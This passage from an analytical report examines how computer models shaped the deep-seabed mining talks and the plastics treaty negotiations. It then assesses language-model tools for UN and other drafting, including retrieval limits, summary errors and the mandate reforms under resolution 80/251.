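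The word "appear" is important in his account. The US government's Sea Grant programme supported Nyhart's research, and people from the mining consortia reviewed drafts, although the team developed more than three-quarters of its cost estimates independently of them. The model also included the American tax code. This helped its reputation, because it had clearly not been prepared for treaty talks and so did not look like a tool for winning them. Governments can't easily plan for this advantage, since people will ask who chose the assumptions in a model commissioned by a government for a negotiation.

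Sebenius also writes that the kind of rationality models offer may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash. Pal gives an example from the financial talks. Developing countries argued that mining under an international authority was politically safer than mining under an unstable government, so companies should accept a lower return. The miners replied that nobody knew how a new authority would behave, so they needed a higher return. Both sides could accept the model's 18 per cent return and still disagree about whether it left anything to tax.

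The same happened with the share of profits that the Authority could tax. Most of the investment was in processing plants on land, and industrialised states would not let an international body tax those. Koh suggested treating 40 per cent of the profits as coming from mining. In the base case, mining and sea transport accounted for about 31 per cent of capital costs and 36 per cent of running costs, but no accounting rule requires profits to be split in proportion to either.

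Most of the evidence that the model helped comes from people close to it. *The Elements of Negotiation Management* (Nyhart and Samarasan, 1987), co-written by the model's creator, says that the model helped bring consensus, but the paper also proposes further work of the same kind and says that it is not based on research findings. Koh's own report is better evidence because he had no model to promote and was sceptical of technical answers. Even so, nobody can rerun the talks without the model to see whether it made a difference.

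Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, later drew on earlier writers for three conditions for using models in this way: all parties should accept the use of models, understand them at some level, and feel that they own the process. He warns against leaving the modelling to technicians, who are as self-interested as anyone else and whose work can give a "false aura of objectivity". Without the three conditions, each side may bring its own model and attack the other's, which he calls, using a borrowed phrase, "the battle of the printout".

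The MIT case fits the first condition well but the third only loosely, because delegates did not build the model. Any sense of ownership must have come from choosing the assumptions together. Samarasan would prefer negotiators to build a simple model of their own and link it to a more detailed one. Diplomats could then follow the logic, though a small delegation might struggle to spare anyone for the work.

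### What the 1982 Convention fixed

The negotiators wrote detailed financial terms into an annex of the Convention for mines that nobody expected to open for years. A miner would have paid $500,000 to apply and a fixed charge of $1 million a year, which it could have set against later royalties. Under the mixed system, the royalty was 2 per cent at first and 4 per cent once the miner had recovered its development costs. The Authority's share of mining profits rose with the miner's return, from 35 to 50 per cent in the first period and from 40 to 70 per cent in the second.

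Nyhart's team later tested the same terms, already in the draft treaty, on a revised model (Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues, *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture*, 1984). The terms lowered the miner's return by slightly more than one percentage point and gave the Authority about $437 million over the life of the mine. A 25 per cent fall in revenue lowered the return by about six and a half points. By this measure, delegates had spent years bargaining over terms that affected the miner's return much less than uncertainty in metal prices did. The rates still mattered to the developing countries because they saw the Authority's income as a main purpose of the system.

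### Why states rejected the terms and nobody mined

States adopted the Convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States led the votes against, and Koh, by then president of the conference, told the Multinational Monitor (1982) that he was "both surprised and disappointed". Germany and the United Kingdom also rejected the treaty. No commercial mining had begun by 1999, when Kikugawa finished his study. The rejection of the treaty and the absence of mining had largely different causes, so a bad forecast alone does not explain both.

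The objections to the treaty were mainly political. *The Development of the Regime for Deep Seabed Mining* (Nandan, Lodge and Rosenne, 2002) attributes the rejection mainly to a failure to settle philosophical and ideological disputes about the seabed system. Industrialised states objected to rules that would force companies to transfer technology and require support for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. The mining consortia's worries in the 1984 study included payments, technology transfer, production limits, limits on mine sites and the structure of the Authority. The model could price the payments precisely, but the study's scenarios left out technology transfer, production limits and site limits. Agreement on a rate of return could not have removed the objections to those rules.

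The industry has failed to develop mostly for economic reasons. In the revised base case, revenue from the three metals was about 50 per cent higher than in the 1978 base case, but capital and operating costs had both more than doubled, although the two cases are not strictly comparable. The new model also allowed more than 20 years between the first research and production. The return after inflation was 9.21 per cent, with a range from −6 per cent under pessimistic assumptions to almost 22 per cent under optimistic ones. Other estimates were also discouraging. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* found an unsatisfactorily low return on an investment of almost $1.5 billion. In *Mining Deep Ocean Manganese Nodules*, written for the US Bureau of Mines, Hillman (1985) calculated after-tax returns of only 7.38 and 6.63 per cent.

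The United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, which gave American companies a possible way around the treaty with a levy of only 0.75 per cent of the metals' value. No mine opened under it. No mine opened in the first years after states dealt with the political objections in 1994, either. If the treaty's terms had been the main obstacle, a mine should have opened after at least one of these changes.

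A dispute over principles could have made mining less profitable even though the fees themselves were affordable. Nyhart and colleagues note that worries about the treaty had already helped to delay the early projects. In their model, a two-year delay just before production cuts the return to 6.64 per cent, a bigger loss than all the treaty's payments cause.

### The 1994 Agreement

The UN Secretary-General began informal consultations in 1990 to bring the industrialised states into the Convention. The consultations led to an Implementation Agreement, which the General Assembly adopted in July 1994 and which prevails over the Convention wherever the two conflict. Nandan and colleagues report that the Agreement removed compulsory technology transfer and subsidies for the Enterprise. Nandan chaired the group that negotiated it, so he is well informed but not a neutral judge of its merits.

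The Agreement also replaced the detailed rates of 1982 with general principles, including fairness to both the miner and the Authority and payments in line with those for mining on land. It left the numbers to the Authority's later rules. A review clause would have kept the 1982 figures and set a date for revisiting them. Removing the figures freed the parties from a forecast made before anyone had mined a nodule commercially, but states would have to negotiate the rates again.

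### The Seabed Authority's payment models

The Authority hired MIT again for the new negotiations, this time its Materials Systems Laboratory. MIT's *Development of an Economic Model* (2022) states the aim as getting the Authority the best revenue that still leaves contractors a satisfactory return, much the same problem that Koh's group faced.

This time there were several competing models. DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) compares those from MIT, the African Group of states, China and Germany. The African model projected a 27 per cent return for miners under a royalty of 2 per cent for eight years and 4 per cent afterwards. According to MIT (2022), whose researchers compared the four models for the Authority, a Chinese report put the return at 17 per cent under a constant 2 per cent royalty.

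The royalties can't explain that gap, because the higher return comes with the higher royalty and the effect of royalties is too small. For a simple untaxed mine that costs $500 million to build and earns $150 million a year for 20 years on sales of $250 million, raising the royalty from 2 to 4 per cent lowers the return by about one percentage point. The International Seabed Authority (2022) published MIT's finding that all four models use much the same method, so most of the disagreement must come from the inputs. The African model's cobalt price, for example, was nearly 30 per cent above the next highest, apparently because it drew on a brief price spike in 2018. A high price makes mining look more profitable and so supports a higher royalty. The Chinese model's lower return supported the argument that the royalty should not exceed 2 per cent.

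States and other interested parties also questioned MIT's assumptions. The International Seabed Authority (2020) lists comments on collection rates, start-up times, processing efficiency, costs, metal prices and the target return. Manganese earned nothing in the 1978 base case, but its price became a problem in the new model. In March 2024, when delegates were about to use the model in negotiations, Andrew Thaler, an outside marine scientist, publicly questioned its manganese prices. Days later, *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars* (Thaler, 2024) reported that an updated version gave lower, more plausible values.

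By November 2022 states had several royalty systems to consider. The royalty could stay the same throughout or change after a first stage, and the rate could be fixed or vary with metal prices. MIT (2022) advised that any of these systems could meet the Authority's objectives, and that states should decide how much revenue and how high a return they wanted before setting rates to match. The model can calculate a royalty only after states have reached Koh's political bargain on those targets.

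In early 2024 the rules for commercial mining still had 30 major unresolved issues, according to a peer-reviewed count cited by The Ocean Foundation (2024), a campaign group. It also cited a judgement that the Authority's target of finishing the rules in 2025 was unrealistic. The Metals Company has since made plans that depend on American rules instead. In August 2025 it forecast an after-tax return of 27 per cent from its Pacific site, according to Engineering News' *TMC touts $23.6bn NPV as it seeks to validate deep-sea mining potential*. The company expected to start commercial production in the last quarter of 2027, citing recent regulatory developments in the United States.

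## Machine-learning projections of treaty options: the plastics negotiations

More than 175 countries agreed in March 2022 to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution. Delegates have had access to a free website, the Global Plastics AI Policy Tool, which uses machine learning to derive part of its calculation from past data. In the acid rain and seabed talks, modellers wrote every equation linking a policy to its effects by hand. Researchers at the University of California's Santa Barbara and Berkeley campuses launched the tool in 2023, shortly before a negotiating session in Nairobi (Leachman, *AI-Powered Online Tool to Combat Plastic Pollution*, 2023). They published the results in *Science* (Pottinger, Geyer and colleagues, *Pathways to reduce global plastic waste mismanagement and greenhouse gas emissions*, 2024).

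### From past data to a baseline

The calculation starts with a database of how much plastic the world has made, traded, used and thrown away. It divides the world into China, North America, 30 European countries and everywhere else, which the paper calls the Majority World. It sorts plastic into eight uses, such as packaging and construction. Each use has its own range of product lifetimes, because a wrapper becomes waste much sooner than a pipe. Waste counts as mismanaged if nobody formally landfills, incinerates or recycles it. The model does not separate litter from open dumping or burning.

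The machine-learning part then uses random forests to project consumption, trade and waste treatment to 2050 from population and GDP per person. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree sorts past cases using simple tests, such as whether GDP per person is above a certain level. The team also tried other methods, but it uses random forests by default because they tend to be better at avoiding overfitting, or learning quirks of the past that won't recur, according to SchmidtDSE's *Plastics Pipeline*, the Berkeley group's guide to the code.

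A forest that averages past outcomes can't predict anything higher than the highest outcome in its data. The developers partly avoid this problem by predicting changes in consumption, which can add up to a level higher than any in the data. Future values for population and GDP come from UN and OECD forecasts, not from the forests.

The world used 547 million tonnes of plastic in 2020 and mismanaged 62 million tonnes of waste. Without new policies, Pottinger and colleagues project consumption of 749 million tonnes in 2050 (95 per cent interval 695 to 789) and mismanaged waste of 121 million tonnes (100 to 139). They note that the OECD projected consumption of 976 million tonnes, far above their interval. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty within their model but not disagreement between models.

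About 90 per cent of mismanaged plastic waste in 2020 arose in the Majority World. The model projects that plastic consumption per person there will rise only from 29 to 34 kilograms a year by 2050, while North America's doubles from 195 to 389. In their guide to the *Global Plastics AI Policy Tool* (2024), Pottinger, Geyer, Biyani and colleagues put the Majority World's share of mismanaged waste in 2050 at about 79 per cent, or 95 million tonnes. If people there used a fifth more plastic than projected and mismanaged the same share of it, global mismanaged waste would rise to 140 million tonnes, just above the top of the published interval.

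### How the tool adds a policy

The forests project a baseline without a treaty. The developers wrote rules to calculate a treaty's effects, so the "AI" in the tool's name refers to the baseline. For a production cap or a recycling mandate, the rules recalculate the flows of plastic directly. For taxes and investments, they use existing evidence, such as how far consumption fell under earlier taxes and what waste facilities cost. The only policy the forests include is National Sword, China's restrictions on waste imports, which enters the waste-trade model as a before-or-after marker.

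| Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Past production, trade and waste | Existing data, extended and split by region |
| Future population and GDP | UN and OECD forecasts |
| Consumption, trade and waste treatment without a treaty | Learned by the random forests |
| Effects of taxes and investments | Estimated from earlier studies and costs |
| Effects of caps and mandates | Calculated from the rule itself |
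| Start dates, speed of introduction and compliance | Assumed |

*Engine Details*, the developers' note on these rules, gives the default dates. Policies begin to take effect in 2025. Taxes and narrow bans reach full strength in 2030, and investments, mandates and caps in 2040. Each policy's effect grows linearly, so a cap has a third of its full effect by 2030. States still had no treaty at the end of 2026, so a delegate should use the tool's option to set a later start date. A late start probably affects the 2050 figure less than the waste that builds up before then.

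The rules also prevent double counting. If one measure requires 10 million tonnes of recycling, another 12 and another 15, the model counts 15 million tonnes instead of adding them up. Where one policy changes how much another must achieve, the developers set the order in which they apply. The packaging tax lowers consumption first, and the recycled-content mandate then applies to the remaining consumption.

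### What the policies achieve

Pottinger and colleagues tested eight policies, running the model 500 times for each with randomly varied assumptions.

| Policy | Mismanaged waste in 2050, million tonnes (95% interval) | Greenhouse gases in 2050, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 (101–139) | 3.35 |
| At least 40% recycled content | 59 (46–72) | 2.79 |
| Cap on new (virgin) plastic at 2020 level | 72 (57–85) | 2.76 |
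| $50 billion for waste management | 74 (53–93) | 3.33 |
| $100 billion for recycling | 91 (73–110) | 3.25 |
| Collect at least 40% of waste for recycling | 91 (75–106) | 3.28 |
| Tax on plastic packaging | 97 (76–114) | 2.78 |
| Less single-use packaging | 103 (85–123) | 2.96 |
| 80% reuse of packaging | 109 (89–129) | 3.06 |
| Package of four | 11 (4–19) | 2.09 |

The package of the recycled-content mandate, the cap, the waste-management investment and the packaging tax would cut mismanaged waste by 91 per cent (86 to 98). The four policies' separate reductions add up to 182 million tonnes, which is more than the total mismanaged waste, so the package's result depends on the rules for handling overlaps between policies.

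The ranking depends on how strict each policy is. A 25 per cent recycled-content mandate might well have ranked below the cap. At the launch in 2023, the team reported that a cap at the 2025 level would reduce mismanaged waste in 2050 by 26 per cent. In the 2024 paper, a cap at the 2020 level reduces it by 41 per cent, although the team had also revised the model by then.

The paper assumes that governments carry out every policy successfully. In *Plastic Treaty Futures*, a rival model, the consultancy Systemiq instead estimates that national action without agreed global rules might at best achieve 60 per cent of each policy's effect. Systemiq extrapolated this figure from the Paris Agreement, says that nobody can establish the true value empirically, and lets users change it. As a rough illustration, if the four-policy package achieved 60 per cent of its projected cut, it would leave 55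 million tonnes of mismanaged waste instead of 11 million.

Delegates should also check figures on the website against the paper. A September 2024 version of the tool's guide gives the same 51.3 per cent cut for a 40 per cent recycled-content mandate in one place and for a 30 per cent mandate in another. It also lists the same cut for a $100 billion investment in waste management that the paper lists for $50 billion.

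### What the developers validated

The developers first tested the forests on cases held back at random from the training data, and the average error for consumption was 1.0 million tonnes. This test is fairly easy because the training data usually include the years on either side of a held-back case. They also removed 2019 and 2020 from the training data and predicted 2019. The error rose to 1.15 million tonnes for consumption and from 1.57 to 2.06 million tonnes for trade in goods.

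This is a sensible check, but it tests predictions only one year ahead, and the tool projects about 30 years. An error of 1.15 million tonnes in the same direction every year would add up to 34.5 million tonnes after 30 years, whereas errors that alternated in direction would largely cancel. A one-year test can't show which is more likely.

The tests also cover only the baseline. No global plastics treaty exists to compare the policy results with, and predicting what a treaty would change is a different task from predicting a world without one. Pottinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not quantify errors in the input data, so the published intervals also exclude these errors.

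### How the tool reached negotiators

*Using Game Design to Inform a Plastics Treaty* (Pottinger, Biyani and colleagues, 2023), a case study by the tool's developers, describes how they took it to the talks. They showed it to government delegations and at events alongside the third and fourth negotiating sessions. They also presented it at the 2024 UN Environment Assembly (UNEA-6), where the programme scheduled a live simulation followed by participants' own policy questions. The website had just over 13,000 page views a day in November 2023, but the count doesn't filter out automated traffic or repeat visits, and much of the traffic coincided with news coverage.

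During the talks, the team sometimes coded a new policy into the tool within 24 hours. It also made an offline version because venue networks were overloaded, and added the random simulations after experts asked about uncertainty. The team could have built an optimiser, like the one used in RAINS to search for the cheapest set of national cuts, but chose not to. It thought a computed "right" answer would undermine its invitation to negotiators to find their own.

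The developers report no case in which the tool changed a proposal, a vote or any treaty text. They would have had difficulty finding one, because they chose not to record who used the tool or what those users concluded. The calculations run in the user's browser, so the server doesn't receive the policies a delegate is considering. This privacy is justified, since a delegation's questions could reveal its position, but it leaves the launch claim that the tool "enables nations to align" on ambitious policies unsupported. The developers do document that the treaty text influenced the tool, since they used the UN's 2023 zero draft to decide which policies to include and emphasise.

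The team's public position may also have limited the tool's appeal. Sebenius found that models are most useful in mediation when they appear independent. At the launch, Douglas McCauley, who directs the Santa Barbara laboratory behind the tool, said that "a weak treaty would be worse than no treaty at all". A delegate from a country that opposes production limits could reasonably see the model as a tool of the other side.

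### What the menu leaves out

Basing the options on the zero draft was defensible because it relied on the negotiators' own document instead of the modellers' preferences. But the developers could include only policies that change quantities of plastic, and many of the disputes concern other things. At the April 2024 session, delegates moved closer together on waste management but remained sharply divided over new plastic, chemicals, finance and the treaty's scope, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–29 April 2024* (2024). In Busan later that year, every issue raised the questions of whether measures would be mandatory or voluntary and whether they would apply globally or nationally (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024).

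| Dispute | What a user can test | What the tool can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Production | A cap on new plastic | Whether the treaty may cover production at all |
| Chemicals of concern | Fewer additives, by weight | Toxicity, exposure and disclosure |
| Finance | The amount invested | Who pays and who controls the fund |
| Trade | A ban on trade in waste | Rules for trade in plastic products |
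| Legal form | The strength of each policy | Whether binding rules improve compliance |

Pottinger and colleagues mention a global tax of one cent per kilogram of new plastic, which would raise more than $5 billion a year. At that rate, raising the package's $50 billion would take up to ten years. The model can estimate the effects of spending the money, especially in the Majority World, but not whether a finance ministry would agree to collect the tax.

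The tool's scoring can also make a measure it includes look unimportant. Removing 90 per cent of additives lowers mismanaged waste by only 1.1 million tonnes, less than 1 per cent of the total, and banning trade in waste lowers it by 0.5 million tonnes. According to the tool's guide, these measures may matter for other reasons, such as health concerns or fairness, which a delegate comparing the bars on a chart could easily miss.

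Users can write their own policies in a built-in code editor, so the menu isn't completely fixed. They can add a new kind of packaging ban this way, but not a fund's voting rules, because the code only moves tonnes of plastic. The interactive design may also make such gaps harder to notice. After half an hour of trying combinations, a user may feel they have explored the whole treaty, not just the parts the developers could code. The paper is clearer about this limit, stating that the model cannot test many measures that could be essential for health and environmental justice.

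Other models have different gaps. Systemiq's includes the choice between binding global rules and national action. The OECD's *Policy Scenarios for Eliminating Plastic Pollution by 2040* covers ten policy instruments and 15 regions, and estimates effects on GDP and each region's financing needs. A delegation with enough staff to consult all three would see more of the issues in dispute.

### The talks at the end of 2026

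The negotiations collapsed in August 2025 after opposition from oil-producing countries, according to AFP's *Plastic pollution* (Premium Beauty News, 2026). Julio Cordano of Chile became chair in February 2026 and held an informal meeting in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July (Jennifer D., *Traité plastique*, 2026). In August, he published an "aid to negotiations", an informal text with options for each article, before a further meeting in Bangkok.

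Scientists have had little visible influence on this text. Trisia Farrelly, a researcher who follows the talks, told Renewable Matter (2026) that Cordano wrote it without consulting scientists and that it cited no scientific evidence. The text also dropped earlier provisions on trade. Observers now have less access to the talks, because the provisional rules admit them only to formal sessions, as IISD reported, and this year's meetings of heads of delegation have been informal.

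Optional wording in Cordano's revised version, released around the end of November, would exclude either the production of new plastic or only its quantity from the treaty. About 100 countries want the treaty to address growing production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, according to the Associated Press in KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* (2026). The European Union says it can't accept a treaty that deals only with waste. The campaign group Ocean Conservancy's response, *A Gut Punch* (2026), adds that chemicals of concern appear only as a bracketed criterion for identifying problematic products, and that a new multilateral fund is also in brackets.

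Either form of the exclusion would rule out the cap, which has the second-largest effect on mismanaged waste of the eight policies and the largest on emissions. A delegate could use the tool to estimate the effect of losing the cap by running the four-policy package again without it. Some governments may have to choose between a treaty without a cap and no treaty, and the result would not settle which is better.

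Delegates plan to discuss the revised text in the week of 7 December, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027. Cordano, who chairs the talks, thinks a deal is possible there, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Amy Youngman of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told Renewable Matter in September that the biggest danger was that the chair's text would become the starting point simply because it was the document on the table.

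## Language models that search, summarise and draft

The models in the acid rain, seabed and plastics talks produced numbers that people used in writing the clauses. A language model can work on the clauses themselves, by finding what states have already agreed on a subject, summarising it, comparing it with a new draft and proposing wording. The UN already gives delegates software for searching and comparing texts, but AI-assisted drafting there is still mostly at the proposal stage.

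### How a tool works on a draft

The United Nations' *Mandate Creation* (2025), a set of briefing slides for member states, uses an earlier edition of the General Assembly resolution on youth as an example. That edition has about 40 preambular paragraphs, which recall earlier texts and give reasons, and more than 30 operative paragraphs, which contain the instructions. The resolution has grown from about 1,900 to 4,500 words since 2011. A delegation preparing the next edition would find 48 documents from eight UN bodies in a search for current sources on youth.

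The first step is retrieval. Before anyone asks a question, the tool splits its stored documents into passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the delegate's question q in the same way and scores each passage p by how nearly the two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

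A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 usually means the texts are unrelated. The tool gives the language model the question and the highest-scoring passages, perhaps 20 of them.

Retrieval fails if the right document is not in the collection, or if its passage ranks too low to be returned, such as twenty-first when the system returns twenty. A delegate can discard irrelevant passages but has no way of noticing that a relevant one is missing. Passages with similar wording can also have opposite effects. "Requests an annual report on youth" and "decides to discontinue the annual report on youth" would score as similar, though the second ends the report that the first requests.

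The model then summarises what it has received, and the usual risk is that it drops a qualifier. In UN texts, the phrase "within existing resources" means that the Secretariat must do something new without new money. According to the United Nations, more than 15 per cent of Assembly resolutions in 2024 requested new activities on those terms, and such resolutions are over four times as common as in 2000. A model could write a fluent summary stating that the Assembly had set up a training programme, but omit that nobody had funded it.

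Duplication is hard to flag reliably because real duplicates are rare. Suppose a tool checks a draft against 1,000 earlier paragraphs, of which 20 contain the same request. If it catches 90 per cent of the duplicates and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it produces 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings are right. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more duplicates.

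Some overlap is also intentional. Since 1990, an average of 20 subjects a year in Assembly resolutions have also appeared in resolutions of the Economic and Social Council or the Human Rights Council. In the report, the Secretary-General accepts that such overlap can be useful if states choose it knowingly, but the wording of two paragraphs doesn't show whether they did.

When the model proposes wording, it may cite a resolution that doesn't exist or attach a real resolution number to the wrong text. It may also change an operative verb, for example from "requests" to the weaker "invites". Reusing retrieved passages is useful at the UN, where delegates value language that states have already accepted, but it also carries old provisions forward. Generated drafts can also slant towards views and phrasing common in the training data.

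The final human edit catches some of these errors. A diplomat will probably spot a strange verb, for example. But an editor who sees only the summary can't restore a missing qualifier, and checking every citation against its source uses up part of the time the tool saved.

### The 2025 mandate review

The UN's interest in such tools comes from UN80, a reform programme that the Secretary-General launched in March 2025. His report that August found that the number of resolutions rose sharply in the General Assembly in the 1980s and in the Security Council in the 1990s and has mostly levelled off since, but that resolutions have kept getting longer. The average Assembly resolution has grown by 55 per cent since 2020 and the average Economic and Social Council resolution by more than 95 per cent, while Security Council resolutions have more than doubled in length since 1995.

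Paragraph 23 of the report proposed more complete registries of mandates, better Secretariat support, closer coordination between the bodies that issue mandates, and AI tools "to assist with mandate drafting". It suggested that these tools could, for example, produce summaries to inform states' decisions and warn of overlaps in draft texts or meeting agendas. These are research tasks, although "mandate drafting" could cover more.

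The slides of 13 October 2025 did go further. Their examples of possible tools included a "drafting module" that would offer language suggestions. Ten days later Ayaka Suzuki, a director in the Secretary-General's office, described AI to the same group of states as an analytical tool, "not one to write or negotiate resolutions", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal Ad hoc Working Group on UN80 initiative*. The two positions are compatible only if suggesting language doesn't count as writing, and that distinction is hard to maintain when a delegate with a deadline accepts a suggestion unchanged.

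The review also asked states to write shorter texts. The proposed duplication warnings could help by giving sponsors a reason to delete paragraphs, but wording suggestions could make texts longer by making paragraphs easier to add. Suzuki put the cost of editing and translating a report of about 8,500 words at $25,000, excluding the work of writing it, so one generated line requesting an annual report of that length would commit the UN to spending that much every year.

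### What states agreed in resolution 80/251

Member states discussed the review for six months in a working group led by Jamaica and New Zealand. IISD reported that civil society groups brought up safeguards for AI when they met the co-chairs in November 2025. The co-chairs explained in the United Nations' *The Co-Chairs of the Ad hoc Working Group on UN80 initiative* that the zero draft of January 2026 called for practical digital tools and a stronger registry of mandates.

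The Assembly adopted the result as resolution 80/251 on 31 March 2026. Carolyn Schwalger, New Zealand's ambassador and one of the co-chairs, said it would have a broad scope and practical measures, including the registry, according to Global Issues' *UN80* (2026). Paragraph 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) makes decisions on mandates "the exclusive prerogative of Member States". In paragraph 29, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General for digital tools that bring together information on mandates, resources, activities and results. Any that use AI "shall have appropriate safeguards and effective human oversight".

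The resolution doesn't define safeguards or oversight. It also doesn't ask for a tool that proposes wording, so the drafting module has weaker backing from states than the registry. The AI condition is part of a request to the Secretary-General, so it is unclear whether it applies to a delegation that writes its amendments with a commercial chatbot. The prerogative in paragraph 1 is about who decides, so a sponsor could table a zero draft written entirely by a model, and adopting it would still be a decision of member states.

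Paragraph 2 may do more to bring language models into the process than the paragraph that mentions them. It requires anyone proposing a new mandate to supply a short concept note covering, among other things, existing mandates on the subject, expected impact and likely cost. Search and summary tools are well suited to this work. In the United Nations' *Briefing by the Co-Chairs*, the co-chairs stressed that the note was for information and must not become another negotiated document. This spares small missions some work, but delegations won't go through the note line by line as they do with a draft. A mistake in its survey of existing mandates could therefore influence the talks without anyone having agreed to it.

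### What the UN has built

The *UN Mandate Source Registry*, the most developed of the UN's tools, is a public website that collects the documents UN entities cite to justify their programmes and funding. It lists 3,959 source documents from 23 bodies, far fewer than the 40,000 or more texts that states have issued since 1946. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't mean that no UN body has dealt with the subject. Suzuki told states that the team was working towards full coverage, especially of older texts.

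AI does a limited part of the work on the present registry. The software separates preambular from operative paragraphs and identifies the actions, entities and deliverables in each resolution. The registry uses only public documents, and people check the output for quality. During an earlier review twenty years ago, a team of about 20, including retirees and student interns, read the resolutions and typed in the entries by hand.

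Suzuki said that some variation in the results was normal. A delegate would want to know how much, because small error rates add up over a long text. If the software misread 2 per cent of operative paragraphs and its errors were independent, it would misread at least one paragraph in about 55 per cent of resolutions with 40 operative paragraphs.

In February 2026 Guy Ryder, the under-secretary-general in charge of UN80, announced a feature that sets past and current editions of a resolution side by side. This may be the most useful function for a busy delegate. Each edition of the Assembly's resolution on disabilities is 85 to 88 per cent similar to the last, according to the October slides. In a text of about 5,500 words, that leaves very roughly 660 to 825 words to examine. Ordinary software can make this comparison without a language model, and it shows the delegate the actual words.

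Almost 100 delegates attended a technical briefing on the registry that month, which shows interest but not how many delegates use it when drafting. According to the United Nations, the Secretariat told states later in 2026 that it had added a list of contacts in the technical secretariats, and it also runs an email address for questions during mandate creation. Delegates can therefore ask a person about a doubtful search result. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Action Plan* (2025) treats support for creating mandates as a separate package of work from the registries and tools.

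| Function at the UN | Documented status |
|---|---|
| Document retrieval and computer-assisted translation for conference staff | Routine use |
| Search of mandates cited in budgets | Open to all delegations |
| AI sorting of paragraphs, entities and tasks | In use inside the registry |
| Side-by-side comparison of editions | Added in February 2026 |
| AI summaries and duplication warnings for drafters | Proposed in 2025 |
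| Suggested wording | Listed as an example in October 2025 |

The routine tools in the first row appear in the United Nations' *DGACM applications*, which describes the conference department's software. Ryder's account of new features in February mentioned neither of the items in the last two rows. States will work with the Secretariat on the registry and related tools until mid-February 2027, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Working Group (AHWG)*.

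The resolution asks the Secretary-General to identify inactive, duplicative or fully implemented mandates by the end of December 2026. States can test that list against their own view of what counts as a duplicate before they trust software to make the same judgement on a draft under negotiation.

### The Bonn exercise with African negotiators

In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries met at the UN climate convention's campus in Bonn and tried a different kind of tool, which helped them prepare for talks rather than write treaty text. The startup ComplexChaos ran the project with the Centre for Multilateral Negotiations. Participants used AI to generate structured questions, find perspectives they had overlooked and combine their inputs during the session. An AI system also interviewed at least one of them about his position.

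The startup's own founders report in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* that 91 per cent of participants found insights they would otherwise have missed, that empathy rose by 35 per cent and that coordination time fell by 60 per cent. These figures come from feedback after the sessions. The article doesn't give the number of participants or describe a comparison group, so readers can't separate the effect of the software from that of bringing negotiators from nine countries together to prepare. A fairer test would give two similar groups the same agenda and amount of time, but give only one group the tool.

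The participants' comments are more informative than the percentages. Sambou Kinteh, from Gambia's environment ministry, said using the tool felt like having someone in the room while negotiating alone. Esther Mireku of Ghana's environmental regulator said it helped to see other parties' perspectives, because this made compromise easier to reach. Both benefits matter to a negotiator with few colleagues to consult.

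Confidentiality is a bigger issue here than with the UN registry, which holds only published texts. A negotiator who explains their priorities to an AI interviewer creates a record of their position, possibly including what they would concede. ComplexChaos is a private company that uses OpenAI's models. Before using such a tool in real negotiations, a ministry would need to know who can read those records and how long they are kept. The plastics tool avoided the problem by running its calculations in the user's browser.

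### The European Commission's drafting software

The European Commission proposes nearly all EU legislation, so its drafting tools affect binding law more directly than the UN's do. Its staff can write legal texts in EdiT, an editor based on the Commission's open-source LEOS software. EdiT stores a draft as recitals, articles and annexes, so it can manage numbering and cross-references and compare versions. These features do not require a language model, but the structure would make one easier to add, because a request to revise Article 7 would refer to a specific piece of text.

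In October 2024 the Commission separately launched a pilot of GPT@EC, an internal language-model tool that staff can use to summarise documents and draft text. It is a general office assistant, and Commission staff rules limit the copying of AI output into official documents. The tool's existence is therefore weak evidence that any passage of a regulation began as generated text. Tracing a passage's origin would require records of how officials used the tool on each proposal and of the changes the European Parliament and the Council made later.

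### The UAE's plan to draft from predicted effects

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to connect federal and local legislation with court rulings, government procedures and public services. The planned system would use large-scale data to track how laws affect people and the economy, and AI would regularly suggest changes. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said it would make lawmaking faster and more precise, and the government expected to speed up the process by as much as 70 per cent. No multilateral institution has announced a system that tracks the effects of its rules and drafts amendments.

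Such a system combines the forecasting models of the earlier cases with the language models of this one. The hard part is working out what a law caused. Suppose a government cuts a licence fee and business registrations rise by 12 per cent. If they rose by 9 per cent in similar districts that kept the old fee, the cut probably explains about 3 points. A system that attributed all 12 points to the cut would recommend further cuts, and readers could not detect the mistake from its well-drafted legal language.

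The 70 per cent figure is an expectation about speed, not about the accuracy of the predicted effects. Evidence of use would instead include an actual amendment, the effect predicted for it in advance, the wording the system suggested, what officials changed, and what happened afterwards.

A treaty body would also struggle to copy the design. A government can order its own courts and ministries to share data, but a multilateral institution would have to persuade each state to provide comparable figures, including figures that might show the state breaking its obligations. States did this for emissions under the acid rain convention, but only after years of bilateral checking.

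### Do small delegations gain the most?

The best argument for these tools is that they give small delegations research help that large ones already have. A single search could replace some of the enquiries a small mission now has to make to several UN offices. The founders of ComplexChaos count more than 120 agenda items and over 100,000 pages of material in climate talks. A mission with three diplomats can't read that much, and even an imperfect summary may be better than going into a meeting unprepared.

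A serious reply is that large delegations can use the same tools and have more people to act on the results. In the invented example below, a small mission has 12 working hours for a text and a large one has 60. AI cuts the research from 10 hours to 4 and the time to prepare each amendment from 2 hours to 1.

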